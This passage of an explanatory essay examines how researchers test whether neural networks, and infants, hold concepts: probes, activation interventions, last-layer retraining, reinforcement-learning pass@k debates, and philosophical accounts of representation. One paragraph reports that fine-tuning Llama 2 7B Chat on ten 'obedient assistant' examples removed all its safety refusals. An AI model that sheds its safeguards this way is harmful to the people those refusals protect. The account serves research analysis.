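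Datta and colleagues conclude that the last layers suppress the correct count. They tracked how much more probability the model gave to its wrong answer than to the right one. In Qwen2.5-3B, three parts of the last two layers widened this gap by about 4, 9 and 8 percentage points. However, the gap widens whenever a network arrives at a wrong answer, even if it never represented the right one. The probes were also less accurate at the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, so some of the information about the correct count may never have reached that point.

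Removing the contribution of those late parts would be a more direct test. If the count is available, accuracy should rise for words with one, two and three occurrences. If the removal only discourages the answer "1", the model might start answering "2" to everything. Datta and colleagues located the parts but didn't try to correct the mistake.

Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, collected long calculations in which a model had written one wrong plus or minus sign and done the rest correctly. The calculations were determinants, which are sums of products of numbers in a grid, and integrals that required a rule with a minus sign in it. They used five models from 2024 and 2025, with 14 to 72 billion weights.

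The researchers replayed each calculation up to the wrong sign, subtracted a "minus" direction from the activations in a few late layers, and checked which sign the model was now more likely to write. In Llama 3.3 70B, this corrected 13 of 14 wrong minus signs in integrals they had set aside for testing. This result alone doesn't show that the model had computed the right sign and that a tendency to write minus had overridden it.

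But in Llama's determinants, the same intervention also turned 131 of 138 correct minus signs into errors, while leaving all 72 correct plus signs unchanged. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the direction represents minus and doesn't distinguish wrong minus signs from right ones. So correcting the errors was not evidence that the model knew the right sign, just as reversing length is not evidence that a network tracks number.

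Copying average activations from correct calculations into wrong ones fixed almost none of the errors. At the layers tested, the correct runs apparently contained no general signal that the wrong runs lacked. The model might still have worked out the right sign earlier, in a form this test couldn't detect.

A failed intervention is even harder to interpret. In Phi-4, subtracting the minus direction changed only 6 of 173 wrong minus signs in determinants, although the late layers clearly contributed to the sign. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) reports a similarly small effect in Llama 3.1 8B. The prompts contained a false statement that conflicted with a fact the model might have learned. The researchers intervened on *attention heads*, which are units that move information through the text. They either disabled a head that favoured the false statement or made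 the two heads that most favoured the fact five times as strong. Either change raised the share of factual answers only from 15% to 22%. The model may not have learned the other facts, but the researchers suspect that their method missed the important heads or that the process is spread too widely for a few heads to control it.

### Unit tests for concepts

Programmers use *unit tests* to check that each part of a program does what it should. In *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, Lovering and Pavlick (2022) designed four such tests for concepts. They based the tests on the philosopher Jerry Fodor's account of what a concept has to be. They used images of simple shapes, to which they gave 18 invented names. A "dax", for example, was a horizontal row of ovals with clean edges. A "slup" differed from a dax only in layout, and a "blick" differed only in shape.

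They tested five image networks, with a linear classifier on top to choose the name:

1. *Is the concept tied to the right property of the image?* Changing only the layout or the shape should change the name accordingly. The networks got about 98% of these names right.
2. *Does the network represent the concept in the same way in different combinations?* A probe for "vertical" that has seen only certain shapes should also work for others. With the narrowest training, the probes were right about 75% of the time, well above chance.
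3. *Can researchers remove the concept without damaging others?* After they remove layout, probes should no longer detect it but should still detect shape and edges. The networks largely passed.
4. *Does the network use the concept to choose a name?* After researchers remove layout, the classifier should confuse a dax with a slup but still distinguish a dax from a blick.

All five networks failed the last test. After Lovering and Pavlick removed the direction for layout, the classifier still distinguished layouts far better than chance. When they removed more directions, it got worse at distinguishing everything, including properties they had meant to leave alone.

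They couldn't determine whether the fault lay with the networks or with the removal. The classifier may have used a single representation of "horizontal ovals" instead of separate concepts of "horizontal" and "oval". Or the removal may have been incomplete, because the method could delete only linearly encoded information and they applied it only to the networks' final output. They also couldn't tell whether the networks combined simple concepts into complex ones over several layers, because probes for the simple concepts and classifiers for the names made errors at similar rates but on different images.

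In *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models*, Davies, Jiang and Zhai (2023) present CALM, a framework that gives a model a score, rather than a pass or fail, for whether its answers depend on the properties that should matter and not on others. They tested BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, on 14 kinds of fill-in-the-blank question, each about a different relation. In "A laser is a ___ which creates coherent light", the relation that should matter is what kind of thing a laser is. The other 13 relations, such as what something is part of, should not affect the answer.

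For each question, they changed the activations for one relation at a time and compared the model's new answers with those an ideal model would give:

competence = average agreement with the ideal model after each change

BERT scored 0.381 and RoBERTa 0.334, although their accuracy on the original questions was almost the same (0.3099 and 0.3094). Two models can therefore be equally accurate while relying on the relevant relation to different degrees. Models with the same benchmark score can similarly differ on reversed pairs.

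Davies and colleagues compare these scores with 0.071, the score of a model whose answers change after every intervention, which would be correct behavior for only one of the 14 relations. If all 14 changes count equally, though, a model whose answers never changed would behave correctly for the other 13 and score about 0.93, so a high score would need a separate check that changing the relevant relation affects the answers. The 14 relations also overlap, since knowing what a tree is made of gives some information about what kind of thing it is.

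### How an intervention can mislead

An intervention can produce *unnatural activations*, combinations of values that no real input would cause. The later layers may then behave in ways they never otherwise would, which seems to be what happened when Sandoval's model produced nonsense. Even a swap can produce unnatural activations, because it may combine a number value from one picture with a length value from another that wouldn't normally occur together.

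Researchers can reduce this risk by making small changes and checking whether unrelated abilities survive. Davies and colleagues limited the change in each activation to 0.1. Researchers can also make an equally large change in a random direction for comparison. In the tests by Agarwal and colleagues, this flipped only one of 923 signs, so disturbance alone didn't explain the effect of the minus direction. But most random directions may have little effect on a network, so a stricter comparison uses the direction for another concept that the network is known to use.

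A subtler problem is that an intervention can activate a *dormant route*, a connection that affects the answer when researchers change it but plays no part in ordinary processing. Suppose one activation is 1 when the top row has more counters and −1 when the bottom row does, but later layers ignore it. A second activation is 0 for every picture, but the network would answer "top" if it rose above 0.5. A probe for number could have the direction (0.6, 0.8), because the second activation is always 0 and so its weight doesn't affect the probe's accuracy.

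Take a picture with h = (−1, 0) and swap in the number value from one with s = (1, 0):

h' = (−1, 0) + (0.6 − (−0.6)) × (0.6, 0.8) = (−0.28, 0.96)

The second activation has risen from 0 to 0.96, so the network answers "top". This makes it look as if the network uses number, although it never does. Copying all of s instead would give (1, 0), which has no such effect because the second activation stays at 0. Researchers can compare a swap along one direction with a swap of the whole layer, and check that the part of the direction that affects the answer also varies with the concept in unaltered inputs. If the partial swap works but the full swap fails, the network may not use the concept. Sandoval's experiment had this pattern, though the full swap may instead have failed because the prompt formats didn't match.

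The intervention may also supply the information the model was missing. Activations from a correct run may already contain the answer, and a strong enough push towards "plus" will make a model write "plus" whether or not it has computed the sign. The check that Agarwal and colleagues ran on correct minus signs can detect this. Another way is to take the replacement activations from an input that shares the concept's value but has a different answer. If swapping in "California" makes a model answer "Sacramento" to a question about capitals, the same swap in a question about the state's largest city should produce "Los Angeles".

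Finally, networks can *compensate for removal*. Davies and colleagues note that BERT's later layers can often recover a property that researchers removed from its early layers, probably because the removal missed information stored in another form. Other parts of a network may also do the same job as the disabled part. In the study of sign errors, removing the minus direction from any one layer usually had almost no effect. Removing it from five layers together sharply reduced Llama's preference for the wrong sign, and the reduction was larger than for any of 40 random sets of five layers.

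To guard against this, researchers can remove a concept from several layers at once and run new probes on the later layers to check that it hasn't come back. They can also restore the removed information and check whether performance recovers, as Elazar and colleagues did. BERT's performance recovered for parts of speech but only partly for grammatical role, so removing grammatical role had probably destroyed other information too. A model can compensate even for a broad removal. Disabling the contributions of 15 layers in Phi-4 lowered the wrong sign's lead by only 1.34 points, compared with a typical lead of 17.8.

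## Further training as a test for AI models

Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained network on a small set of examples. It changes the weights and so affects every later answer, whereas an intervention on activations affects one input at a time. It is the closest counterpart to training studies with children, such as Gelman's, and researchers draw a similar inference from it. If a few examples, or a change to the last layer alone, make a network succeed on a wide range of conflict items, the network probably already represented the target concept, and the training only gave that concept more influence over the answer.

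Researchers can measure this more exactly than they can with children. They can count the examples a network needs, freeze most of its weights to limit what it can learn, and check for transfer with conflict items unlike those in the training set. They can also give the same lessons to an untrained network of the same design:

relative cost = examples the trained network needs / examples the untrained network needs

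Suppose the trained network needs 200 examples to get 90% of the conflict items right and the untrained one needs 20,000. The trained network needs only 1% as many examples, so the earlier training clearly helped. But it may have helped only in a general way, for instance by teaching the network to detect edges and shapes. A third network, whose earlier training left out the concept, can help test this. If it also needs about 200 examples, the first network's fast learning isn't evidence that it had the concept.

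### Retraining only the last layer

To repair the bird classifier, Kirichenko and colleagues replaced its last layer with one trained on a small set of pictures in which all four combinations of bird and background were equally common. The new layer had about 4,000 weights, and the more than 23 million in the rest of the network stayed fixed. They used the same method on three other tasks. The table shows percentage accuracy before and after retraining.

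| Task | Proxy | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the bird a landbird or a waterbird? | Background | 74.9 | 92.9 | 98.1 | 94.2 |
| Does the person have blond hair? | Sex of the person | 46.9 | 88.3 | 95.3 | 91.3 |
| Does one sentence contradict or follow from another? | Words such as "no" and "never" | 65.9 | 74.7 | 82.8 | 82.1 |
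| Is the comment toxic? | Mention of a group, such as Muslims | 55.6 | 70.1 | 92.1 | 87.2 |

The averages fell because the proxies help with typical examples. The gain was smallest on the task with pairs of sentences. Another method, which trains the whole network and gives extra weight to the group it performs worst on, reached 77.7% there. The fixed layers may have lacked some of what that task requires.

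Retraining the last layer also did little to change a network that classified objects by texture. The network was shown images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. When it chose one of the two objects, it chose the one matching the shape 21.4% of the time. Retraining the last layer on images without the usual textures raised this to 34.0%, but a network trained from scratch on such images reached 81.4%. The first network had some information about shape, but apparently too little, or not in a form that a last layer could easily use.

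Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks from random starting weights, so the networks' features could not have come from earlier training on general photographs. Each image had a 0 or a 1 in its top half and something harder to recognise in its bottom half: a 7 or a 9, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck. The label depended on the bottom half, but in one version the top digit matched the label in every training image. The networks relied entirely on the top digit and got 0% right in the worst group. With a new last layer, however, they got 99% right for the images with a 7 or a 9.

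They then tried the same retraining on a network that had learned only to tell 0s from 1s. It got 92.5% right on 7s and 9s, 92.1% on coats and dresses, and 61.4% on cars and trucks. The features that distinguish a 0 from a 1 evidently also help distinguish a coat from a dress. The networks trained on images that always had a matching digit did no better than this comparison network on clothes and vehicles, so their success after retraining is not evidence that they had learned the target. The networks trained with a matching digit in only 95% or 99% of images beat the comparison network on all three tasks. Without the comparison network, all these results would have looked like evidence of a misapplied concept.

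### Fast learning by networks that were never taught the skill

*General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) makes this comparison on a larger scale. The researchers trained models on chess games, web text, molecules written as strings of letters, or Othello games, but withheld the training targets for one skill, such as keeping the king safe in chess. They later restored the targets and counted the tokens (words or parts of words) each model needed to reach a fixed level of competence. Models with enough general training needed 30% as many tokens as an untrained model in chess, 24% in web text and 38% for molecules.

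The amount of further training a model needed to learn the skill was easier to predict from how far its general training had progressed than from its current score on the skill. Learning three or four times as fast as an untrained network is therefore weak evidence that a network already has a particular concept.

Even when a model learns much faster, it can be learning something new. In Othello, a player who has no legal move must pass. Models never trained on this rule learned it in about eight weight updates. They already had to work out which moves were legal, so they may have needed to learn only what to do when there were none. Children who heard the story of the green birds may have learned quickly for a similar reason.

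The chess models scored between 0.32 and 0.50 on king safety before the withheld training targets were restored, so they had already learned something relevant from the rest of the game. Withholding the training targets for a skill doesn't remove every trace of the concept, so for models trained on ordinary text, it is hard to arrange a comparison with a model that has had no exposure to the concept.

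### How an easy proxy slows learning

The number of examples a network needs also depends on the proxy. *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias* (2021) describes how Lovering and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned language models on artificial and more natural tasks in which a proxy often gave the right answer. The amount of data a model needed to rely on the target depended on how easily a probe could extract the target, compared with the proxy, from the model's activations.

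One measure of this *extractability* is Voita and Titov's description length, which is shorter when a probe can learn a property from few examples. Dividing one length by the other gives the relative ease:

relative ease of the target = description length of the proxy / description length of the target

If the proxy takes 100 kilobits and the target takes 400, the ratio is 0.25, and we should expect the model to need many conflict items before it switches to the target. If the lengths are reversed, the ratio is 4 and a few conflict items may be enough. According to *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023), training by reward has the same bias towards features that are easier to extract.

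A network may learn slowly for reasons that have little to do with whether it already represents the target concept. Two networks might represent number equally well, but the one that represents length more clearly will take longer to stop judging by length. Researchers can reduce this problem by fine-tuning on a balanced set, in which the proxy doesn't predict the answer, as Kirichenko and colleagues did.

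Extractability predicts what a model will come to rely on during fine-tuning better than it shows what the model relies on afterwards. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) examined language models after training meant to stop them from using proxies, such as the number of words two sentences share, and found that the proxies had become easier to extract from the models' activations.

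### Abilities that ordinary prompts don't bring out

If a network learns a concept before it can use it on request, researchers who track it throughout training might see the two happen at different times. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, looked for this in models that generate small pictures from a coded description. They trained the models on large red, large blue and small red circles, then asked for small blue ones, which required the models to vary size and colour separately.

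With the ordinary description, some of the five training runs produced small blue circles almost every time after about 8,000 training steps, and others never did. Two other methods produced the right pictures from all five runs after about 6,000 steps, but not earlier. The researchers could add or subtract the directions for concepts such as "blue" in the activations, or they could exaggerate the colour in the description.

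This timing partly addresses the worry that an intervention supplies the missing concept. If a push towards "blue" could make any network draw small blue circles, it should have worked earlier too. Park and colleagues also put the part of the finished model that processes the description into earlier versions of the same model. These versions began to draw the right pictures from about the same point in training as the other methods started to work. The later training therefore seems to have mainly connected the description to abilities the model already had. Someone who fine-tuned a model at 6,000 steps and saw quick success would have been right to infer that the ability was already there.

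They found a similar gap with photographs of celebrities. After two million training steps, a model still didn't generate images of women wearing hats when asked, but they could make it do so by changing its activations. However, most of their evidence comes from simple shapes with two or three independent properties, and they note that real concepts often depend on each other.

A model can also lose an ability it has already shown, and how quickly further training restores it may indicate whether the loss was real. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) describes a test with Llama 2 7B Chat, which initially refused every harmful request in a standard set. The researchers fine-tuned it on just ten examples that gave it a new identity as an obedient assistant, going through them ten times, and it stopped refusing altogether. They thought it implausible that ten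 examples had erased what the model had learned from around 100,000 examples of safe behaviour. They then trained it on ten harmful requests paired with the original model's refusals, which restored the lost performance.

Ten examples are very few for teaching a model to recognise harm in general, but they might be enough to teach it to refuse everything, which would also score 100%. Two comparisons would make the evidence stronger. Testing the model on harmless requests with similar wording would show whether it still distinguished them from harmful ones. Giving the same ten examples to a model without safety training would show how much they could teach by themselves.

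### A model that predicts orbits but not forces

Fine-tuning can also reveal that a network lacks a concept we might expect it to have. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network with 109 million weights to predict the positions of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions were almost perfect, even for systems it hadn't seen. In the simulation, the planets moved according to Newton's law of gravity:

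F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

Here F is the force between the sun and a planet, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, and r is the distance between them. If the network predicted orbits by tracking these quantities, a few examples should be enough for it to learn to predict the force. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned it on the true forces at 1% of the points in our solar system's orbits, and its predictions for the other points were poor.

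They then fine-tuned it on the size of the force in thousands of systems and used a program to search for a formula that fitted its predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of systems, and none was close to Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. When they gave a simple comparison method the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law every time. So the examples were enough for a learner that already had the right quantities.

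Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace part of the failure to how the network received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval a code unrelated to the others, so the network had to learn which intervals were next to each other. It learned this only roughly, and without accurate distances it couldn't use a law that depends on them.

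Liu and colleagues trained new networks on simplified orbits, using ordinary coordinates with some added noise. They then used linear probes to measure how well the activations tracked two sets of quantities. One set described the force, and the other described the planet's elliptical path, which Johannes Kepler identified before Newton explained it. A score of 1 means the probe recovers a quantity perfectly.

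| Earlier positions the network could use | Probe score for force | Probe score for ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

A network given a long record of the orbit can fit an ellipse and continue along it, but one given only two positions has to work out how the planet is accelerating. The networks with the longer record also predicted orbits more accurately, so nothing in standard training favoured Newton's approach. A network that fails the force test may therefore have a good concept of an orbit, though not Newton's. Liu and colleagues used probes rather than fine-tuning, so we don't know whether their two-position network would also learn to predict forces from a few examples.

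The fine-tuning evidence for Othello is more mixed. Vafa and colleagues trained networks to predict moves, gave each possible board a random label, and fine-tuned the networks on 100 labeled examples. A network that tracks the board should give the same label to any two sequences of moves that lead to the same board. The trained transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, scored 0.703 on this measure, and an untrained one scored 0.708. The trained transformer did worse than the untrained one (0.624 against 0.843) on a second measure, which tested whether a network treated different boards differently.

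Yet the trained transformer learned three other tasks that depended on the board better than the untrained one did, so its earlier training had taught it something useful about the board. For example, it was 95.6% accurate at judging which player had more pieces, compared with 75.4% for the untrained transformer. The networks may have tracked the legal moves as a proxy for the board, since they tended to treat different boards more alike if the same moves were legal on both. When Vafa and colleagues trained a network to draw the board, it often made mistakes that left the legal moves unchanged.

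A smaller test shows why failure to extrapolate isn't enough to diagnose a missing concept. Vafa and colleagues gave three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) the positions of a planet at 450 times and the size of the force at ten of them. Most of their predictions of the force at the other times were poor. All three models could have stated Newton's law if asked, but the prompt didn't say that the numbers were forces, and the models failed to recognise that the law applied.

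### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

The largest dispute of this kind is about *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a common way to make language models better at mathematics and programming. A model writes several answers to a problem, a program checks them, and training makes the successful answers more likely. The question is whether the model learns to solve problems that were beyond it or only becomes more likely to give solutions it could already produce.

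Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after this training by letting them try each problem many times. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose the original, or *base*, model solves one problem 10% of the time and another 2% of the time. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. With one attempt per problem, its average score rises from 6% to 45%. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, but the trained model solves only the first.

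Yue and colleagues found this kind of reversal in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. To check that the base models weren't just guessing the final answers, the researchers read the working on the hardest grade-school problems. The base model had reached the right answer on 25 of these, and for 24 of them at least one of its solutions had valid working.

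They also tested *distillation*, in which a model trains on solutions written by a stronger model. This raised the score however many attempts the model was given. The model seems to have learned something new from the stronger model's solutions, while training with reward mostly made its existing solutions more likely.

The comparison depends on how much a model may write. According to *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026), base models tend to write longer or less disciplined solutions, so a tight limit cuts off more of them and can create or hide a reversal. There is also no obvious number of attempts at which to stop. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) counts an ability as new only if the base model couldn't solve the problem with any number of attempts. Taken literally, this definition would exclude almost every ability, because a language model usually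 gives every possible text some tiny probability.

Later evidence mostly supports Yue and colleagues, at least for short training of small models. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to track the features of a model with 1.5 billion weights during training. The features that grew stronger were mainly for layout, such as breaks between steps. When they strengthened those features in the base model, its score rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, slightly above the trained model's 17.5%. But answers counted only if they were both correct and in the right format. When they ignored the format, accuracy changed much less, so most of the gain came from putting answers in a form the grading program could recognise.

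In a related model, Du and colleagues found 29 problems that the trained model got right but the base model got wrong when it always chose the most probable next word. The base model solved all 29 at least once in 64 attempts. This is not very surprising, because it was already right on 23.5% of single attempts, so these problems were not far beyond its ability. Longer training did raise accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8% when format was ignored in scoring.

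*What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) divides the improvement on physics and competition mathematics into three parts: finishing an answer within the length limit, being right more reliably, and solving problems that the base model got wrong in all eight attempts. The third part was small, even though it can include problems the base model could already sometimes solve. A base model that solves a problem 5% of the time will fail all eight attempts about two times in three. The researchers also checked physics problems that only the trained model had solved. About nine in ten of the new steps that a person confirmed also appeared in the base model's attempts.

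*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) gives a mathematical account of the reversal. It treats a model as a mixture of strategies used across many problems, and training as a shift towards the strategies that earn more reward. Once strategies specialise in different problems, any shift that raises the score on single attempts must reduce success on some problem, which explains how training can narrow a model's range. But in this account, training multiplies the probability of each existing strategy, so a strategy with zero probability stays at zero. The theory therefore can't show whether real training ever creates a strategy.

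Other researchers think that further training can give a model new abilities. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theories about language models, describes work in which long training with periodic resets led models to strategies absent from the base model. *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (2026) objects that reports of new abilities usually depend on restrictive training designs that guide the model towards known solutions. The model may still learn something new in those cases, but part of it comes from the training design.

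The best case that training creates new abilities involves combining familiar steps. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training improves the separate steps until the model can complete chains it couldn't before. Suppose a problem takes 20 familiar steps and the model gets each one right 60% of the time. It will complete the chain about once in 27,000 attempts. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 95%, it will succeed 36% of the time.

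Experiments give this idea some support. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained models to combine given numbers into a target number. The models then solved problems with more numbers and with arrangements of operations they hadn't practised. In *Composition-RL* (2026), models that practised on pairs of linked problems did much better on chains of three than models that practised on single problems. Among models with 8 billion weights, the one trained on pairs reached 73.7% accuracy, compared with 46.4% for the one trained on single problems. These are average accuracies, so they don't show whether the model trained on single problems could have solved the same chains with more attempts.

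*OMEGA* (2025) found that models trained separately on two mathematical skills often did well on each but didn't reliably combine them. Training brought no improvement on problems that mixed greatest common divisors with the roots of polynomials. When a problem called for a different kind of strategy from the ones in training, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings. Reward can strengthen only what a model produces, so telling a model that its other attempts were wrong doesn't help if it never tries the needed strategy.

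## Blended, partial and competing concepts

Training can turn something a model does one time in ten into something it does reliably, with no obvious point at which the model acquires the ability. It can be just as unclear when a learner has acquired a concept. The learner may have the concept only weakly, have it alongside an older idea that conflicts with it, or have many narrow rules that together produce the same answers as the concept in most cases. Before we can ask how much of a concept a learner has, we need to know which concept it is, and that can be hard to settle.

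### Horses, and cows on dark nights

The philosopher Jerry Fodor, whose account of concepts Lovering and Pavlick turned into unit tests, described the difficulty in the 1980s. Suppose someone has an internal state that becomes active when they see a horse, and also when they see a cow on a dark night. We want to say that the state means "horse" and that the person has made a mistake about the cow. But if a state means whatever reliably activates it, this one means "horse or cow on a dark night", and the person was right. By the same reasoning, no state could ever be wrong. Fodor called this the *disjunction problem*, after the "or".

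The bird classifier's "waterbird" score rises for waterbirds and for landbirds in front of water. Here too, we can describe the network as misapplying a concept of waterbirds or as correctly applying a concept of "waterbird or bird in front of water".

Philosophers have proposed several ways to choose between such descriptions. Fred Dretske suggested that a state means whatever activated it while the person was learning and teachers could correct mistakes. Fodor objected that a cow seen on a dark night during that period would also have activated the state. Dretske's proposal also can't be used to tell whether a state means the target or the proxy when the two always occur together in training.

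A state might instead mean whatever activates it in good conditions, such as daylight, but which conditions are good depends on what the state means. For example, dim light is good enough for a state that means "something large nearby".

Ruth Millikan, Karen Neander and others hold that an internal state's meaning depends on the function that evolution or learning gave it. The standard difficult case is a frog that snaps at any small, dark, moving thing. If nearly all such things in its ancestors' pond were flies, catching flies and catching small, dark, moving things were equally good for them, so we can't determine from their history whether the frog's state means "fly" or "small, dark, moving thing".

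Fodor answered that the mistakes depend on the correct cases. Cows activate the state only because they can look like horses. If horses stopped activating it, cows would stop too. But if the person bought a lamp and cows stopped activating it, horses still would. This is hard to test in a person. In the bird classifier, Kirichenko and colleagues found that bird and background add to the score almost separately, so neither seems to depend on the other. By Fodor's standard, the network's final score may mean something like "waterbird or water", even though the network has features that track the bird alone.

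### Criteria for representation in a network

Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), doesn't try to settle which theory is right. She takes three conditions that many philosophers accept and turns them into tests for language models. A pattern of activations represents a property of the input if:

1. the activations carry *information* about the property;
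2. the model *uses* that information to do its task;
3. the activations could, at least in principle, *misrepresent* the property.

Her example is a model that wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical. Explaining this error by saying that the model took "waltzes" for a verb makes sense only if some part of the model represents parts of speech and can get them wrong.

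A successful probe meets the first condition. For the second, researchers change the activations so that probes become less certain about the property, and check whether the model's output gets worse. Nobody knows exactly how the later layers use the activations, so Harding requires the change to make every plausible probe less certain. She suggests that plausible probes are linear and no larger than necessary. The change must also preserve other information, which is difficult because the same activations carry information about many properties.

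The third condition needs a notion of information that allows for error. As *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out, Dretske's doesn't, because on his definition a state can carry the information that something is so only if it is so. Harding instead measures how uncertain a probe's prediction is, whether or not the prediction is correct. If a probe gives one of two labels a probability of p, the uncertainty is:

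H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The entropy of a probe's choice between "noun" and "verb" is 1 bit when each has a probability of 0.5, and about 0.08 bits when one has a probability of 0.99. If the probe gives "verb" a probability of 0.99 for "waltzes" in a sentence where it is a noun, the activations clearly encode the wrong part of speech. We could then change the activations towards "noun". If the model now accepts the sentence, the wrong encoding probably caused it to reject the sentence before.

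This makes the disjunction problem manageable only because the researcher chooses the property and the task in advance. Harding notes that under some theories of function, a state is not mistaken when it works as usual in unusual surroundings. An image of a landbird pasted onto a lake might be such a case.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects the third condition and objects to defining representation relative to one task, because a state that a model uses for many purposes explains more than a state tied to a single test. The working definition of a concept used so far also requires varied contexts but doesn't specify how many, so it already involves a question of degree.

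### A memory strong enough for looking but not for reaching

The best-developed case that having a concept is a matter of degree comes from research on babies. At three and a half months, babies look longer at events that would be impossible if a hidden object still existed, but they don't retrieve hidden objects until about eight months. Many psychologists concluded that young babies know the object is there but can't yet plan to move one thing to get another.

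Munakata, McClelland and colleagues (1997), in *Rethinking Infant Knowledge*, tested whether difficulty with planning explains why babies fail to retrieve hidden toys. They taught three groups of 12 seven-month-olds to pull a towel or push a button to bring a distant toy within reach, then lowered a clear or an opaque screen in front of the toy. The action was the same with either screen. In the third experiment, which gave equal practice with both screens, babies behind the clear screen pushed the button on 67% of trials with a toy and 41% without one. Behind the opaque screen, the figures were 51% and 50%. So difficulty with planning can't be the whole explanation, at least for babies who can learn the action, which nine or ten others in each experiment never did.

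Munakata and colleagues then built a small neural network to show how one memory could be good enough for looking and too weak for reaching. It worked as follows:

1. The network received a simple scene, one step at a time, in which a barrier moved in front of a ball, stayed there for a while and moved away.
2. Its 15 internal units received the current scene and also their own previous activations, so they could carry a trace of the ball while it was out of sight.
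3. The network predicted the next scene, and training reduced the difference between the prediction and what came next. A large difference stood for a baby's surprise, and so for longer looking.
4. A second output, standing for reaching, used the same internal units but started training later and learned at a tenth of the speed.

The researchers measured the network's knowledge of the hidden ball by comparing scenes with and without one:

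sensitivity = predicted ball when one is hidden − predicted ball when none is there

Sensitivity to the hidden ball rose gradually with training and was lower when the ball had been out of sight for longer. Partway through training, the looking output was sensitive to a hidden ball, but the reaching output was sensitive almost only to a visible one. This matches what seven-month-olds do.

A simplified version of the arithmetic shows why. Suppose the trace keeps a fraction r of its strength at each step, so that after t steps its strength is:

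memory = rᵗ

Suppose also that looking needs a memory strength of 0.2 and reaching needs 0.6. With r = 0.7, the memory after three steps is 0.34, which is enough for looking only. With r = 0.95 it is 0.86, which is enough for both. The same memory lasts longer in the second case, but the baby has gained no new concept.

Munakata and colleagues tested which part of the network mattered by stopping the reaching output from learning at an early stage while the memory kept improving. The network came to reach for hidden balls about as well as the normal network did. When they instead froze the memory and let the reaching output learn, reaching improved less, and long delays still impaired it. This suggests that babies could start to reach for hidden toys mainly because their memory gets stronger.

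The network shows that this explanation could work, but not that it is true of babies. The researchers designed the reaching output to learn more slowly, and they acknowledge that looking and reaching might instead depend on separate systems in the brain. They also accept that a full concept of lasting objects, combined with a poor general memory, could explain the same results, but they object that this account does not explain why memory improves.

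### Searching in the old place

Babies who can find a hidden toy still search in the wrong place when its hiding place changes. An experimenter hides a toy at place A several times, and the baby finds it each time. The experimenter then hides it at place B while the baby watches, but the baby reaches for A. The 1997 network didn't simulate this error, but *Infant perseveration and implications for object permanence theories* (Munakata, 1998) describes a later network by the same psychologist that did.

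In the later model, an *active* memory of the toy at B competes with *latent* traces of A, which are changes that earlier trials left in the network's connections. LibreTexts' *Development of PFC Active Memory Strength and the A-not-B Task* explains that the older networks differ from the younger ones only in having stronger connections among the units that hold the active memory. The table applies the formula above to invented numbers to show the effect of this difference.

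| Age | r | Pull towards A | Memory of B after 2 steps | Memory of B after 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Youngest | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.25, reaches to B | 0.06, reaches to B |
| Middle | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.64, reaches to B | 0.41, reaches to A |
| Oldest | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.90, reaches to B | 0.81, reaches to B |

The model correctly predicts more errors after longer delays. Adele Diamond found in 1985 that babies who made the error stopped making it when she shortened the delay by two or three seconds. Less obviously, the model also predicts that the youngest babies will make the error less often than older babies, because their active memory is so weak that it leaves little trace of A.

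Clearfield, Diedrich and colleagues (2006), in *Young infants reach correctly in A-not-B tasks*, tested 14 babies every month from five to eight months old. Only 15% made the A-not-B error at five months, but 85% did at eight months. A correct answer can therefore come from having less of the relevant ability. However, at six months most of the babies were already reaching to the wrong place on the A trials, which the 1998 model doesn't allow for. To make the task easy enough for five-month-olds, Clearfield and colleagues also left both objects in view and waved one of them, so the result isn't about hidden objects.

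A rival model predicted the same result for a different reason. In this model, the competing memory is of the arm movement, and very young babies reach too unsteadily to form such a memory. Clearfield and colleagues followed two babies through their first year and found that the error appeared around when their reaching became steady. Dineva and Schöner extended this kind of model in *How infants’ reaches reveal principles of sensorimotor decision making* so that each decision to reach leaves its own trace.

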